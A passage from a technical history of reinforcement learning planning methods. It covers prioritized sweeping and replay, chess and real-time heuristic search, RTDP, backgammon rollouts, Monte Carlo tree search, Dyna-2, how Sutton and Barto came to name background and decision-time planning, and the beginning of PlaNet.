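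Q(s̄,a) ← Q(s̄,a) + γT(s̄,a,s)Δ

This takes about as much computation as calculating a priority, so the planner can update every predecessor immediately instead of only queuing it. In a maze where a move could end on any of 15 squares, Peng and Williams's method did considerably worse than Moore and Atkeson's. The new method, with a single round of updates per step, did nearly as well as re-solving the entire model at every step, which took over 400 times as much computation.

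All these methods need a table of states. *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2008) extended the idea to problems too large for such a table. The agent describes each state by a list of numerical features and estimates its value as a weighted sum of them. It cannot list the states that lead to a given state, so it works backward from feature to feature. Its model includes a matrix F, whose entry Fᵢⱼ shows how strongly feature j at one step predicts feature i at the next. When an error δ changes the weight of feature i, feature j gets the priority |Fᵢⱼδ|.

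With such approximations, the standard learning rule can diverge if it trains on states in different proportions from those the agent meets, and choosing updates selectively can change those proportions. Sutton and colleagues proved that, when the agent is evaluating a fixed policy with a suitably stable linear model, planning converges to the same answer whatever distribution the simulated features come from, provided that they cover every direction in the feature space. This lets the planner choose its updates for speed. Their theory was less complete for an agent that is also improving its policy.

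Their experiments had mixed results. On a chain of 98 states described by 25 features, the planning methods generally learned faster than a model-free one. On Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, only one form of prioritized sweeping clearly beat the model-free method at estimating values. That form, based on work by McMahan and Gordon, queues what the agent has just encountered, while the original form immediately queues its predecessors. When the agent also had to learn to drive the car, planning helped early on but gave no clear advantage in the second half of training.

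Finding predecessors is even harder when the model is a simulator that only runs forward. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) identifies this as the main obstacle to backward search in large problems and suggests that agents could learn an approximate reverse model.

The form in wider use today avoids the obstacle by giving up predecessors. In prioritized experience replay, which Schaul and colleagues introduced, an agent stores real transitions and trains again on those with large errors more often. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to language models and gives the usual rule, in which the probability of drawing transition i is

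P(i) = pᵢᶜ / Σ pₖᶜ

where pᵢ is the size of the transition's error plus a small constant, and the exponent c, between 0 and 1, sets how much priorities count. With c = 1, a transition with ten times the priority comes up ten times as often, and with c = 0 all are equally likely. Frequent replay would make rare outcomes look common, so the method gives those transitions less weight in training. Prioritized sweeping needs no such correction, because its model stores the probabilities separately.

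Replay is not planning in the strict sense, because it uses recorded transitions rather than simulated ones. *Organizing Experience* points out that a Dyna agent can add the predecessors of a high-priority state to its queue, whereas replay can only repeat stored transitions. Prioritized replay can still help a planner by improving its model. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) added prioritized replay to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on simulated experience, and found that it consistently reduced the error in the learned dynamics.

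## Search from the current state before it was called decision-time planning

Game programs have searched forward from the current board position since the earliest years of computing, whereas prioritized sweeping works backward from something the agent has just discovered. In 1948, Alan Turing and David Champernowne began designing a chess program called Turochamp, which was too complex for the computers of the time. In 1952, Turing played a game against a colleague by working out the program's moves himself. In 1956, a program at Los Alamos played a simplified form of chess on a 6-by-6 board. It looked four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and took about 20 minutes to choose each move.

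### How a chess program searches

Programs like these use heuristic search. The heuristic is a rough formula for scoring a position, for example by adding up the values of the pieces. To choose a move, the program does the following:

1. It generates its legal moves from the current position, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. The result is a tree with the current position at its root.
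2. It applies the formula to the positions at the ends of the branches, the leaves.
3. It backs the scores up toward the root. A position where the program is to move gets the highest score among the positions that can follow, and one where the opponent is to move gets the lowest.
4. It plays the move with the highest backed-up score.
5. It discards the scores and starts again after the opponent's reply.

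Suppose the program can play A or B and looks two moves ahead. The opponent's two replies to A lead to positions that score +3 and −2, and the replies to B lead to +1 and 0. The opponent would choose −2 after A and 0 after B, so the program plays B. If it examines B first, it can stop examining A as soon as it finds the reply worth −2, because A is already worse than B. This shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, never changes the program's choice.

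Search can correct errors in the formula. If a queen takes a pawn, a formula that only counts pieces records a gain of 1. Looking one move further may reveal that the opponent can take the queen, which usually counts as 9. According to Sutton and Barto, deeper search with a perfect model and an imperfect value function usually produces better decisions. They attribute the improvement to concentrating updates on positions that could follow immediately.

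Each extra move of depth requires far more computation in chess than in the corridor, where the agent had only two choices. With 30 legal moves in each position, a search four moves deep has 810,000 leaves, and one six moves deep has 729 million. Conventional programs also learned nothing from these searches. People usually designed the scoring formula, and it stayed the same however many searches the program ran.

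### Korf's real-time search

Programs for puzzles and route-finding generally had no opponent or time limit, so they looked for a complete solution before making a move. A*, the shortest-path algorithm to which Moore and Atkeson compared prioritized sweeping, works this way. Korf (1987) pointed out in *Real-Time Heuristic Search* that waiting for a complete solution makes such methods unsuitable for real-time use. He proposed searching a limited distance, making one move and searching again, as chess programs do.

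At the limit of the search, Korf's program scores each position n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of getting there from the current position and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the cost still to come. In a sliding-tile puzzle, h can be the total distance of the tiles from their correct squares. With no opponent to consider, the program backs up the lowest f and takes one step toward it. It does not commit to the second step, because a search from the new position may recommend a different one.

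An agent that forgot each search could move back and forth between two promising positions forever. Korf's algorithm, Real-Time A* (RTA*), prevents this by storing a new estimate of the distance to the goal for every position the agent leaves. Suppose the agent is at S and can go to A, which seems to be 3 moves from the goal, or B, which seems to be 5. Counting the move from S, the estimated distance is 4 through A and 6 through B. The agent goes to A and stores 6, the second-best estimate, for S, because it would return to S only to try B.

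In a follow-up paper, Korf (1988) proved that RTA* always finds a solution if the number of positions is finite, every move has a positive cost and the goal is reachable from everywhere. The initial estimates only have to be finite. If the agent were stuck in a loop, each lap would raise the lowest estimate in it, until leaving the loop had a lower estimated cost than staying in it.

Storing the second-best figure causes a problem on later trips, though. If A really is 3 moves from the goal, then S is 4 moves from it, and the stored 6 would make an agent less likely to pass through S. Korf's learning version, LRTA*, therefore stores the best figure, 4. He proved that over repeated trips its estimates become exact along every optimal path from a starting position to the goal. The proof assumes that the first estimates are never too high and that the agent starts from randomly chosen positions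 and breaks ties at random.

Korf tested RTA* on sliding-tile puzzles, averaging over 1,000 starting arrangements:

| Puzzle | Moves searched ahead | Positions generated per move | Average solution | Average optimal solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tiles | 10 | 92 | 42 moves | 21 moves |
| 15 tiles | 22 | 2,622 | 106 moves | 53 moves |
| 24 tiles | 25 | 4,057 | about 400 moves | about 100 moves (estimate) |

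The solutions were two to four times as long as necessary, but the program found them in tenths of a second for the smallest puzzle and tens of seconds for the largest. Korf reported that no heuristic search program had solved the 24-tile puzzle before.

LRTA* chooses each move by searching from the current position, but it also builds a table of estimates that it keeps after each search. When it looks only one move ahead, it updates these estimates in the same way as Sutton's relaxation planning, except that it minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards. In his 1990 summary of Dyna for the NIPS conference, Sutton listed Korf's work among the AI search methods related to Dyna's theory.

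### Real-time dynamic programming

Barto, Bradtke and Singh (1995), in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming*, extended LRTA* to problems in which an action can have several possible outcomes. In their method, RTDP, an agent in state s uses its model to calculate each action's expected reward plus the expected value of the next state. It stores the highest total as the new V(s) and takes the action that produced it, so the same calculation improves the table of values and chooses the action.

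This makes RTDP a mixed case. Like a decision-time planner, the agent plans for its current state immediately before acting. However, it keeps the new value, and after many visits the table holds a good policy for all the states that matter. The agent can also use spare time between actions to update other states, such as those it finds by searching ahead. It can also follow simulated trajectories instead of real ones, which is background planning.

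Unlike the full sweeps of classical dynamic programming, RTDP can ignore states the agent has no reason to visit. Sutton and Barto compare the two on a racetrack, where an agent has to drive a car around a bend and across the finish line in as few steps as possible. The car could get into 9,115 states, but only 599 of them can occur when it starts from the starting line and drives optimally. The results are averages over 25 runs:

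| | Value iteration (full sweeps) | RTDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computation until convergence | 28 sweeps | 4,000 episodes |
| Updates until convergence | 252,784 | 127,600 |
| Steps to cross the finish line | 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |

RTDP updated about 80% of the states no more than ten times each and never touched about 290 of them.

Much of the gap comes from the two methods' different tests for convergence. Value iteration stopped when no value changed by more than 0.0001 in a sweep, whereas RTDP stopped when the car's times levelled off. Sutton and Barto also checked how well the car drove after each sweep and found that value iteration already had a nearly optimal policy after 136,725 updates, only 7% more than RTDP needed. This check requires considerable extra computation, so a program would not normally use it to decide when to stop.

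Barto and colleagues proved that, in problems of this type, RTDP finds a policy that is optimal for every relevant state even if it never visits some of the others. The result holds if all rewards before the goal are negative, some policy is certain to reach the goal, and the initial values are at least as high as the true ones. The last condition ensures that the agent never overlooks a better route because it underestimated that route's value. Korf's requirement that distance estimates never be too high serves the same purpose.

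### Rollouts in backgammon

Searching every branch takes particularly heavy computation in backgammon, because the tree branches for each roll of the dice as well as for each move. Backgammon players had another way to judge a position, called a rollout, in which they played the position out many times with different dice rolls and averaged the results. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) turned rollouts into a method for choosing moves.

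Their program starts with a base player, which can be any existing policy. For each legal move, it simulates many games that begin with that move, with the base player making all later decisions for both sides. It then plays the move with the best average result. The computation required is roughly the number of legal moves times the number of games per move times the length of a game, so it grows in proportion to game length instead of exponentially.

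Simulating games to choose each move was still a lot of work for the computers of the time. A typical decision has about 20 legal moves, which often differ in value by only 0.01 points, so the program would need at least 10,000 simulated games of each move. Tesauro and Galperin reduced the work by dropping moves that were very unlikely to be best, or that were too close to the best to matter. Even then, one real move required about a million decisions by the base player. They ran the games in parallel on IBM supercomputers, usually with 16 to 32 processors.

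To measure the benefit, they used about 800 test positions and calculated how many points per game each player lost through its choice of move:

| Base player | Loss per move without rollouts | Loss per move with rollouts | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Simple network with added noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 |
| Simple network | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
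| Simple network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 |
| Larger network, 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.0032 | 4.8 |
| TD-Gammon, 80 hidden units | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6 |

TD-Gammon was Tesauro's program, a neural network that had learned backgammon by playing against itself. It and the other large network were too slow to play out whole games, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped the simulations after 7 steps for TD-Gammon and 11 for the other, and used the network's estimate of the position reached. They acknowledged that the last result deserves some suspicion, because TD-Gammon had also generated the data for grading the moves. That version was also slow, at 65 seconds per move. A faster version took 18 seconds and reduced the loss by a factor of 4.5, to 0.0027. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006.

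Rollouts also improved the simple network's play in complete games, reducing its average loss to TD-Gammon from 0.52 points per game to 0.01, which is within the margin of error.

### Why a rollout is one step of policy improvement

Call the base player's policy π, and let Q_π(s,a) be the expected result of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. A rollout estimates this number for every action available in the current state and chooses the highest:

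π′(s) = the action a with the highest Q_π(s,a)

The base player's choice is among the candidates, so if the estimates are accurate, the new choice must be at least as good. A rollout makes this improvement once, in one state, while policy iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming, makes it in every state, then evaluates the improved policy and repeats the process.

The program runs new rollouts at each turn, so it plays the improved policy throughout the real game. In its simulations, however, it still plays its later turns like the base player, so it can misjudge a move. Suppose one move leads to a position that the base player would win half the time and an expert 90% of the time, while another leads to a position that either would win 60% of the time. The program would choose the second move, even if rollouts on later turns would let it play the first position like an expert.

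Tesauro and Galperin described policy improvement as usually an "extensive off-line procedure" and presented theirs as an "on-line" algorithm that works in real time. Their contrast is close to the later distinction between background and decision-time planning. They also considered training the base player on the results of its rollouts, which would have made each search improve the next. MuZero was later trained on its search results in a similar way, using tree search and a learned model.

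### The four steps of Monte Carlo tree search

Go was difficult for both approaches. Nobody had found a simple formula for scoring its positions, and a move's effect may appear only after a hundred more moves. Rollouts need no scoring formula, but the simulated players do not improve during the search.

*Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) combined random simulations with a growing tree. As more simulations pass through a position, Coulom's method gradually shifts from averaging their results to using the value of the best move. His program, Crazy Stone, won the gold medal for 9-by-9 Go at the 11th Computer Olympiad. That year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, which became the best-known rule for deciding which branches to explore.

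A basic Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) begins with only the current position in its tree and repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program follows moves through the tree, favouring those with good results so far but also trying neglected ones, until it reaches a leaf.
2. **Expansion.** It usually adds one or more new positions to the tree below that leaf.
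3. **Simulation.** It plays the game to the end from there, using a fast and often random rollout policy for both sides.
4. **Backup.** It uses the result to update the visit count and average of each move it followed inside the tree. It stores nothing for the moves beyond the tree.

The program then plays the move with the highest average or the most visits. In UCT, the selection step chooses the action with the highest

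Q(s,a) + c√(2 ln N(s) / N(s,a))

where Q(s,a) is the action's average result, N(s) the number of visits to the position, N(s,a) the number of times the program has tried the action there, and c a constant that sets how much it explores. Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is 1. One move has won 48 of 80 simulations and another has won 10 of 20. Their averages are 0.6 and 0.5, but with the exploration terms they score 0.94 and 1.18, so the program tries the second move next. If that simulation is a win, the second move's average rises to 11/21, or about 0.52.

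Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the results of earlier simulations to guide later ones, so both sides' simulated play improves inside the tree. MCTS can therefore go beyond the single improvement step of a plain rollout. UCT, a version of MCTS, converges to optimal play given unlimited time and memory. Sutton and Barto largely credit MCTS with raising computer Go from a weak amateur level in 2005 to a grandmaster level in 2015.

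MCTS is decision-time planning, although many versions start each new search with the part of the previous tree below the current position. The saved results don't help in positions outside that part of the tree, because MCTS stores a separate average for each position and cannot apply results from one position to a similar one.

### Dyna-2 and its two memories

In *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories* (2008), David Silver, Richard Sutton and Martin Müller at the University of Alberta presented Dyna-2 to combine searches like these with lasting knowledge. Dyna-2 has two sets of weights for estimating values. The permanent memory holds general knowledge from past experience, and the transient memory holds corrections for the current situation.

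Each memory describes a state and action by a list of features, φ, and gives each feature a weight, θ. With a bar marking the transient memory, the two value functions are

Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ

Q̄(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ + φ̄(s,a)·θ̄

The first value function uses only the permanent memory, and the second adds the transient correction. A later article, *Temporal-difference search in computer Go* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2012), gave an example from chess. The permanent memory might value a bishop at 3.5 pawns. In a closed endgame, where a bishop has little room to move, the transient memory might subtract 1, so the program would value this bishop at 2.5.

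The agent uses and updates the two memories as follows:

1. At the start of a game, it sets the transient weights to zero.
2. Before each move, it simulates complete games from the current position, choosing moves mainly by Q̄. After each simulated step it computes the error r + Q̄(s′,a′) − Q̄(s,a), where a′ is the next action it chooses, and adjusts only the transient weights.
3. When time runs out, it normally plays the move with the highest Q̄.
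4. After real moves, it computes the corresponding error from Q alone, r + Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), and adjusts only the permanent weights.

The system becomes an ordinary model-free learner if the transient memory is removed, and a search method if the permanent memory is removed. That search method can reproduce Monte Carlo tree search if it uses a table instead of general features.

For 9-by-9 Go, Silver and colleagues used nearly a million features, each detecting a particular pattern of at most 3 by 3 points. Such patterns can be misleading. For example, Go players normally consider the "empty triangle" a bad shape, but it is occasionally the right one. The permanent memory can learn that the shape is generally bad, while the transient memory can learn that it is good in a particular situation.

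They trained the permanent memory beforehand on 100,000 games of self-play, then tested their program, RLGO, against a standard opponent, GnuGo. With the permanent memory alone, RLGO won only 5% of its games. With the transient memory alone, it did slightly better than UCT at the same number of simulations, and with both it did much better. In the 2012 tests, RLGO needed 5,000 simulations per move to outperform GnuGo with only the transient memory, but 2,000 with both. Comparing equal numbers of simulations favours RLGO, however, because it ran about 2,000 per second while the UCT program ran about 6,000.

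RLGO also played on a public server that rated Go programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. It reached 1350 with conventional alpha–beta search and the permanent memory, 2030 with Dyna-2, and 2130 when it used alpha–beta search after the Dyna-2 simulations. The strongest traditional search programs were rated about 1800. The best MCTS programs, which had far more built-in knowledge of Go, exceeded 2600.

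### How long search results stay useful

In the 2012 article, Silver and colleagues also tested whether to keep the results of a search. With only the transient memory and 10,000 simulations per move, RLGO had a rating of about 1700. When it chose moves using values from a search six moves earlier, its rating fell to about 1200, the level it reached with ordinary learning and no search. Clearing the weights before every search also lowered its rating, by 400 to 800 points. The old values were therefore poor for choosing moves but a good starting point for the next search.

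This may explain why the transient memory did not help MoGo, one of the strongest MCTS programs. Silver and colleagues used RLGO's values to initialize new positions in MoGo's tree. MoGo won 61% of its games against GnuGo with no initial values, 68% with values from the permanent memory alone, and 67% with the transient corrections added. MoGo often searched ten or more moves ahead, by which point the corrections were probably out of date.

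### Does Dyna-2 combine both kinds of planning?

Dyna-2 combined stored values with planning from the current state ten years before Sutton and Barto named background planning and decision-time planning. Whether it includes background planning depends on what counts as simulated experience. In the general design, the permanent memory learns only from real experience, so its updates involve no planning. Simulated experience updates only the transient memory, whereas the original Dyna used it to improve its lasting values.

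In Go, however, the "real" experience was self-play before the match. Because the rules of Go are a perfect model, playing both sides is much the same as simulating games from the opening position. If those games count as simulated, RLGO planned in the background for 100,000 games and then at decision time before each move.

In 2008, Silver and colleagues wrote of "sample-based learning" from real experience and "sample-based search" from the current state, without using the terms "background planning" or "decision-time planning". They called the corresponding memories a "permanent learning memory" and a "transient planning memory". In 2012 they renamed these the long-term and short-term memories, and introduced the word "temporality" for concentrating an agent's resources on its current situation.

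## How the textbook came to name the two kinds of planning

Sutton and Barto began revising their 1998 textbook in 2012, the year Silver and colleagues wrote about "temporality". They put drafts of the second edition online as they worked. The early drafts contrast search with other planning methods but do not name the two kinds of planning. The terms "background planning" and "decision-time planning" were both in place by 1 January 2018.

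### From "part of a policy computation" to "decision-time planning"

The 2014–15 draft has no section on the distinction. Its chapter on planning covers Dyna and prioritized sweeping, then heuristic search, followed by an empty heading for Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Sutton and Barto set heuristic search apart from the rest of the chapter because it uses the stored value function to choose better actions without changing the function. They call it "planning as part of a policy computation", but have no corresponding phrase for what Dyna does.

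At this stage Sutton and Barto suspected that choosing actions was not the most important aspect of heuristic search. They thought heuristic search might also suggest better ways to order the updates to a stored value function, for example by concentrating on actions whose values are close to the best available. The chapter's summary lists it with prioritized sweeping as another way to focus updates, in this case on the successors of the current state.

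The 2016 draft, apparently the 455-page version that the Nuit Blanche blog post *Book* (2016) announced on 26 September, has a new section called "Planning as Part of Action Selection". In it, Sutton and Barto describe two ways of thinking about planning. One kind of planning keeps improving a stored policy or value function for every state. The other begins and ends after the agent encounters each new state, and its output is "not really a policy, but rather a single decision".

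The text already contains most of the content of the later definitions, but the wording is still clumsy. Sutton and Barto place heuristic search among the "planning-as-part-of-action-selection methods" and describe MCTS as an example of "planning as part of the policy". The other kind of planning still has no name, though they come close to one when they recommend "doing planning in the background" for agents that must respond quickly.

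Sutton and Barto probably needed a general term because they now had more than one method of decision-time planning to cover. In 2014–15, the chapter explained only heuristic search. By 2016 they had written the section on MCTS, and they later added one on rollout algorithms. With a shared introduction, they didn't have to explain the same idea in all three sections.

The contents page of the draft of 5 November 2017 lists this introduction as section 8.8, under its final title, "Planning at Decision Time". The draft of 1 January 2018 contains the full section, in which Sutton and Barto define "background planning" and "decision-time planning". The three paragraphs that introduce and compare the terms hardly changed before publication.

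The names therefore entered the book between the 2016 draft and 1 January 2018. They may already have been in the November draft, or in one that Sutton and Barto dated 19 June 2017. Brea's 2017 paper on prioritized sweeping also describes that method as background planning, which suggests the names entered the book before January 2018, unless he added the term in a revision.

At least one software paper, published in 2021, credits the two terms to the textbook's first edition of 1998, which is almost certainly a mistake. The first edition covers Dyna and heuristic search, but if Sutton and Barto had already named the two kinds of planning there, they would have had little reason to write "planning-as-part-of-action-selection methods" in 2016. The two editions have the same authors and title, so they are easy to mix up in a list of references.

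Sutton and Barto do not credit the distinction to anyone else. The historical notes at the end of their chapter cover the origins of almost every section but omit section 8.8, which introduces the distinction. The names appear to be their own, although others had drawn similar contrasts before. For example, Tesauro and Galperin presented rollouts as an "on-line" form of policy improvement.

### Four features in two definitions

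In the printed book, Sutton and Barto define background planning as using simulated experience from a model "to gradually improve a policy or value function". This planning helps improve the stored values for many states, including the current one, well before the agent selects an action there, so it "is not focused on the current state".

In decision-time planning, the agent begins and completes its planning after it reaches a new state. It selects a single action, then starts planning afresh in the next state.

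In 2016 they introduced these as two ways of thinking about planning. In 2018 they introduced them as ways of using planning, and said there were "at least two". The newer wording makes it easier to see that one agent can do both, and it allows for uses that fit neither description.

The definitions and the discussion that follows them combine four features:

| Feature | Background planning | Decision-time planning |
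|---|---|---|
| When planning starts | Before the agent meets the state in which it will act | After the agent meets that state |
| Which states it focuses on | Many states | The current state |
| What it outputs | A better stored policy or value function | One action |
| What happens to the results | The agent keeps them | The agent usually discards them |

The last feature, what happens to the results of planning, is less strict for decision-time planning than the other three. Sutton and Barto mention it two paragraphs after the definition, and write only that agents "typically" discard the results. Background planning must keep its results because the agent looks them up later.

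Sutton and Barto give several reasons for choosing one kind of planning over the other. They recommend background planning when an agent must respond at once, because it has no time to plan before acting. In chess, they consider it reasonable to discard the results of planning after each move because positions rarely recur. Focusing on the current state has a separate benefit, which they illustrate with a person who may play more chess than checkers over a lifetime. During a game of checkers, it still helps that person to think about checkers, and about the position on the board in particular.

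A conventional chess program matches decision-time planning on all four features. The basic form of Dyna clearly matches background planning on the last three, but the first depends on how the programmer arranges the loop. Four features with two options each allow 16 combinations, although some would be pointless, such as planning for many states in advance and keeping nothing. The two definitions describe only two of these combinations, so some real methods fall between them.

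### Looking one step ahead

Sutton and Barto give an "almost degenerate" example of decision-time planning, in which an agent that stores values only for states chooses a move by looking one step ahead. The example fits the definition because the computation starts in the current state, concerns only that state and produces one action.

If this one-step calculation counts as decision-time planning, two agents can be classified differently just because they store their knowledge in different forms. In the corridor from the first section, one agent may have stored 0.81 as the value of moving right from A, which it only has to look up. Another may have stored 0.9 as the value of being at B, and must multiply it by the discount factor of 0.9 before it can compare moving right with moving left. Both agents may have planned in the background in the same way, and both go right, but only the second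 is also a decision-time planner.

The terms therefore describe computations better than they describe whole agents. Any minimum search depth for "decision-time planning" would also be arbitrary, because Sutton and Barto treat heuristic search as the same idea as picking the best-looking next state, extended beyond a single step.

### Reusing a search tree

Many MCTS programs keep part of their search tree from one move to the next. If 300 of a program's 1,000 simulations pass through both the move it then plays and the opponent's actual reply, the next search can start with the results of those 300. Some of the planning for the new position therefore took place before the program reached it, which conflicts with the requirement to begin and complete planning after reaching each new state.

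Sutton and Barto changed how they described what MCTS keeps between moves. Their 2016 draft said that its values are typically "computed on each step and then discarded", but explained a few pages later that the next search begins with whatever remains of the old tree below the new position. The printed book is more consistent, saying that MCTS "does not have to retain" values or policies between moves, though many implementations keep some that are likely to be useful for the next search.

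They classify MCTS as decision-time planning in either case. This is reasonable because the program still runs a new search at each move and uses it to choose one action, but it means "begin and complete" cannot be a strict test. A strict test would also exclude chess programs that search during the opponent's turn, because they predict the reply and start planning from the resulting position before the opponent has moved.

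### Storing the results of a search

An agent can also focus its planning on its current state and keep everything it learns. Sutton and Barto write that in general "one may want to do a mix of both", as RTDP and Korf's LRTA* already did.

A harder case to classify is an agent that reaches a new state, simulates 1,000 trips from there, applies every update to its permanent table and then looks up the best action. This planning has the timing and focus of decision-time planning, but its immediate output is an improvement to the permanent table.

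The definitions leave it unclear how to classify this agent. In the chapter summary, Sutton and Barto describe decision-time planning as done "as part of the action-selection process". The simulated trips serve to choose the next action, so it seems best to call them decision-time planning with a lasting by-product. Dyna's usual loop has the same timing, so timing alone would not justify this classification. But the simulated trips all start from the current state, whereas Dyna can update any state the agent has visited.

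All of this is consistent with the book. Right after the definitions, Sutton and Barto write that the two ways of planning "can blend together in natural and interesting ways", but that researchers have tended to study them separately, which is a good way to understand them at first. They offer the distinction partly as a teaching aid, and later authors who use it to sort algorithms into two groups treat it as stricter than the book does.

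### Timing and memory as separate choices

At the end of the chapter, Sutton and Barto list choices that a designer has to make when building a reinforcement learning method. Three of them separate features that the two definitions combine:

- **Location of updates:** which states, or actions in those states, to update.
- **Timing of updates:** whether to make updates as part of selecting actions, or only afterward.
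- **Memory for updates:** whether to keep the new values permanently, or only while computing an action.

Background planning is defined as planning done well before an action. This is consistent with the word "afterward", because updates made after one action also come before later ones.

These choices describe the mixed cases more precisely than the two names do:

| Method | Location of updates | Part of selecting an action? | How long the values last |
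|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | Any state the agent has visited | No | Permanently |
| Conventional chess search | Positions that could follow the current one | Yes | Until the program moves |
| MCTS with a reused tree | Positions that could follow the current one | Yes | While the position remains in the tree |
| Basic RTDP, acting in the real environment | The current state | Yes | Permanently |

Dyna and chess search differ in all three columns, so the contrast between them is clear. RTDP shares its timing with chess search and its memory with Dyna, so calling it only "background planning" or only "decision-time planning" would leave out something important.

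Sutton and Barto already thought of memory as a separate choice before they had names for the two kinds of planning. In the 2014–15 draft, they wrote that planning methods differ only in the kind and order of their updates and in "how long the backed-up information is retained". They did not present the list in the final book as complete, and noted that its items can overlap. They also wrote there that an agent can sensibly maintain several value functions computed in different ways. Dyna-2 is one such agent, with permanent and transient memories.

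### Why "offline" and "online" mean something different

Researchers already had a pair of terms, offline and online planning. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's most widely used general textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use the words in two slightly different ways. When they discuss search, an offline method computes a complete solution before the agent takes its first action, while an online method alternates between computing and acting. When they discuss decisions with uncertain outcomes, an online method does much of its computation at each decision point instead of relying on results prepared in advance.

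*Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022) distinguishes offline from online methods. Offline methods work out a policy for the whole problem before the agent acts, while online methods plan from the current state and consider only states reachable from it. The chapter on online planning includes rollouts, forward search and Monte Carlo tree search, much the same methods that Sutton and Barto discuss under decision-time planning.

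The two pairs of terms agree at the extremes but not in the middle:

| When and for which states the agent plans | Older terms | Sutton and Barto's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts acting, for all states | Offline | Background |
| While it is running, mostly for states other than the current one | Depends on the definition | Background |
| On reaching a state, for that state | Online | Decision-time |

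Dyna belongs in the middle row. It alternates between computing and acting, which makes it online in Russell and Norvig's first sense, but it chooses actions by looking up stored results, which makes it closer to offline in their second sense. Kochenderfer and his co-authors avoid this problem by discussing Dyna and prioritized sweeping in a separate chapter on model-based reinforcement learning, where they present them as ways to decide which values to update.

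Sutton and Barto could hardly have used "online planning" for search at decision time, because they already used "online" for Dyna. Their 2014–15 draft opens the section on Dyna with the issues that arise when an agent plans "on-line, while interacting with the environment". In 1990, Sutton had used "execution-time planning" to mean much the same thing. From "background" and "decision-time", readers can tell whether the planning is done to choose the next action, without having to know what an author means by "online".

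"Offline" has since become more ambiguous. Offline reinforcement learning now usually means learning from a fixed set of recorded data, without new interaction. An agent that learns offline in this sense can still plan online, by learning a model from the data and searching with it before every move.

The newer terms also fit some planners poorly. A route-finding program that uses A* in the ordinary way plans a whole route from the agent's current position, and the agent then follows it. Russell and Norvig would call this offline search. Sutton and Barto count the classical search methods of AI as decision-time planning, but they describe these methods as searching again in every state the agent encounters. A program that plans only once outputs a whole route rather than a single action, and it does not improve a policy for many states, so it does not fit the definition of decision-time or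 background planning well.

### Who adopted the terms

The two terms spread mainly among researchers in model-based reinforcement learning. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (Alver and Precup, 2022) credits them to the textbook's 2018 edition and describes the two kinds of planning as common in the field. It also applies the terms to older work, listing Tesauro and Galperin's rollouts as a decision-time method.

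Their short explanation is narrower than the original definitions. A decision-time planner "mainly plans in the moment", and a background planner plans in parallel to its interaction with the environment. This keeps the difference in timing but drops the other three features. The explanation fits Dyna but not a program that computes its whole policy before it starts to act. Sutton and Barto would count such a program as background planning, since they name dynamic programming along with Dyna as typical of it. The word "mainly" allows for agents that do some of both.

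Murphy also uses both terms in his 2024 survey. Others use only one. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, a set of slides for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces Dyna under the heading "Background Planning." The definitions of a model and of planning on the same slide come from Sutton and Barto's 2018 edition. Later slides cover difficulties with learned models, including the computation needed to update every state in a very large problem and prediction errors that build up over long simulations.

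In their survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2023) instead organize the subject by the state at which planning starts, how much computation it gets, how it works, and how it connects to learning and acting. Planning can start at a random state, one the agent has visited, one with a high priority or the current one. The agent can use the results to choose an action, to train its policy or value function, or to do both. Under this scheme, a program that searches before each move and then learns from the search is an ordinary combination of these options, whereas in Sutton and Barto's terms it is a blend of two kinds of planning.

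## From PlaNet to Dreamer, one kind of world model used in both ways

Danijar Hafner and his colleagues built PlaNet and Dreamer, a year apart, as agents that learn to control simulated robots from camera images. Both use the same kind of learned model. PlaNet searches with the model before every action, while Dreamer uses it to train a policy and then acts without searching. Comparing the two is therefore close to a controlled comparison of decision-time and background planning, although they differ in more than when they plan.

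### Predicting without drawing images

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, short for Deep Planning Network. Its input images are 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers per image. Predicting whole images would be slow for a planner that has to compare thousands of possible futures, so PlaNet compresses the images it has received into a much shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts future latent states instead.

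The model is called a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), and its latent state has two parts. One part, h, carries memory from step to step and contains nothing random. The other part, s, is a random draw, so that the model can represent several possible futures. To predict ahead, the model repeats three calculations:

- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which updates the memory from the previous state and action;
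- sₜ ~ p(sₜ | hₜ), which draws the random part from a distribution that depends on the memory;
- rₜ ~ p(rₜ | hₜ, sₜ), which predicts the reward.

When a real image arrives, an encoder network combines it with hₜ to infer sₜ. During training, a decoder network, which the planner never runs, also learns to reconstruct each image from the latent state. This forces the state to hold useful information.

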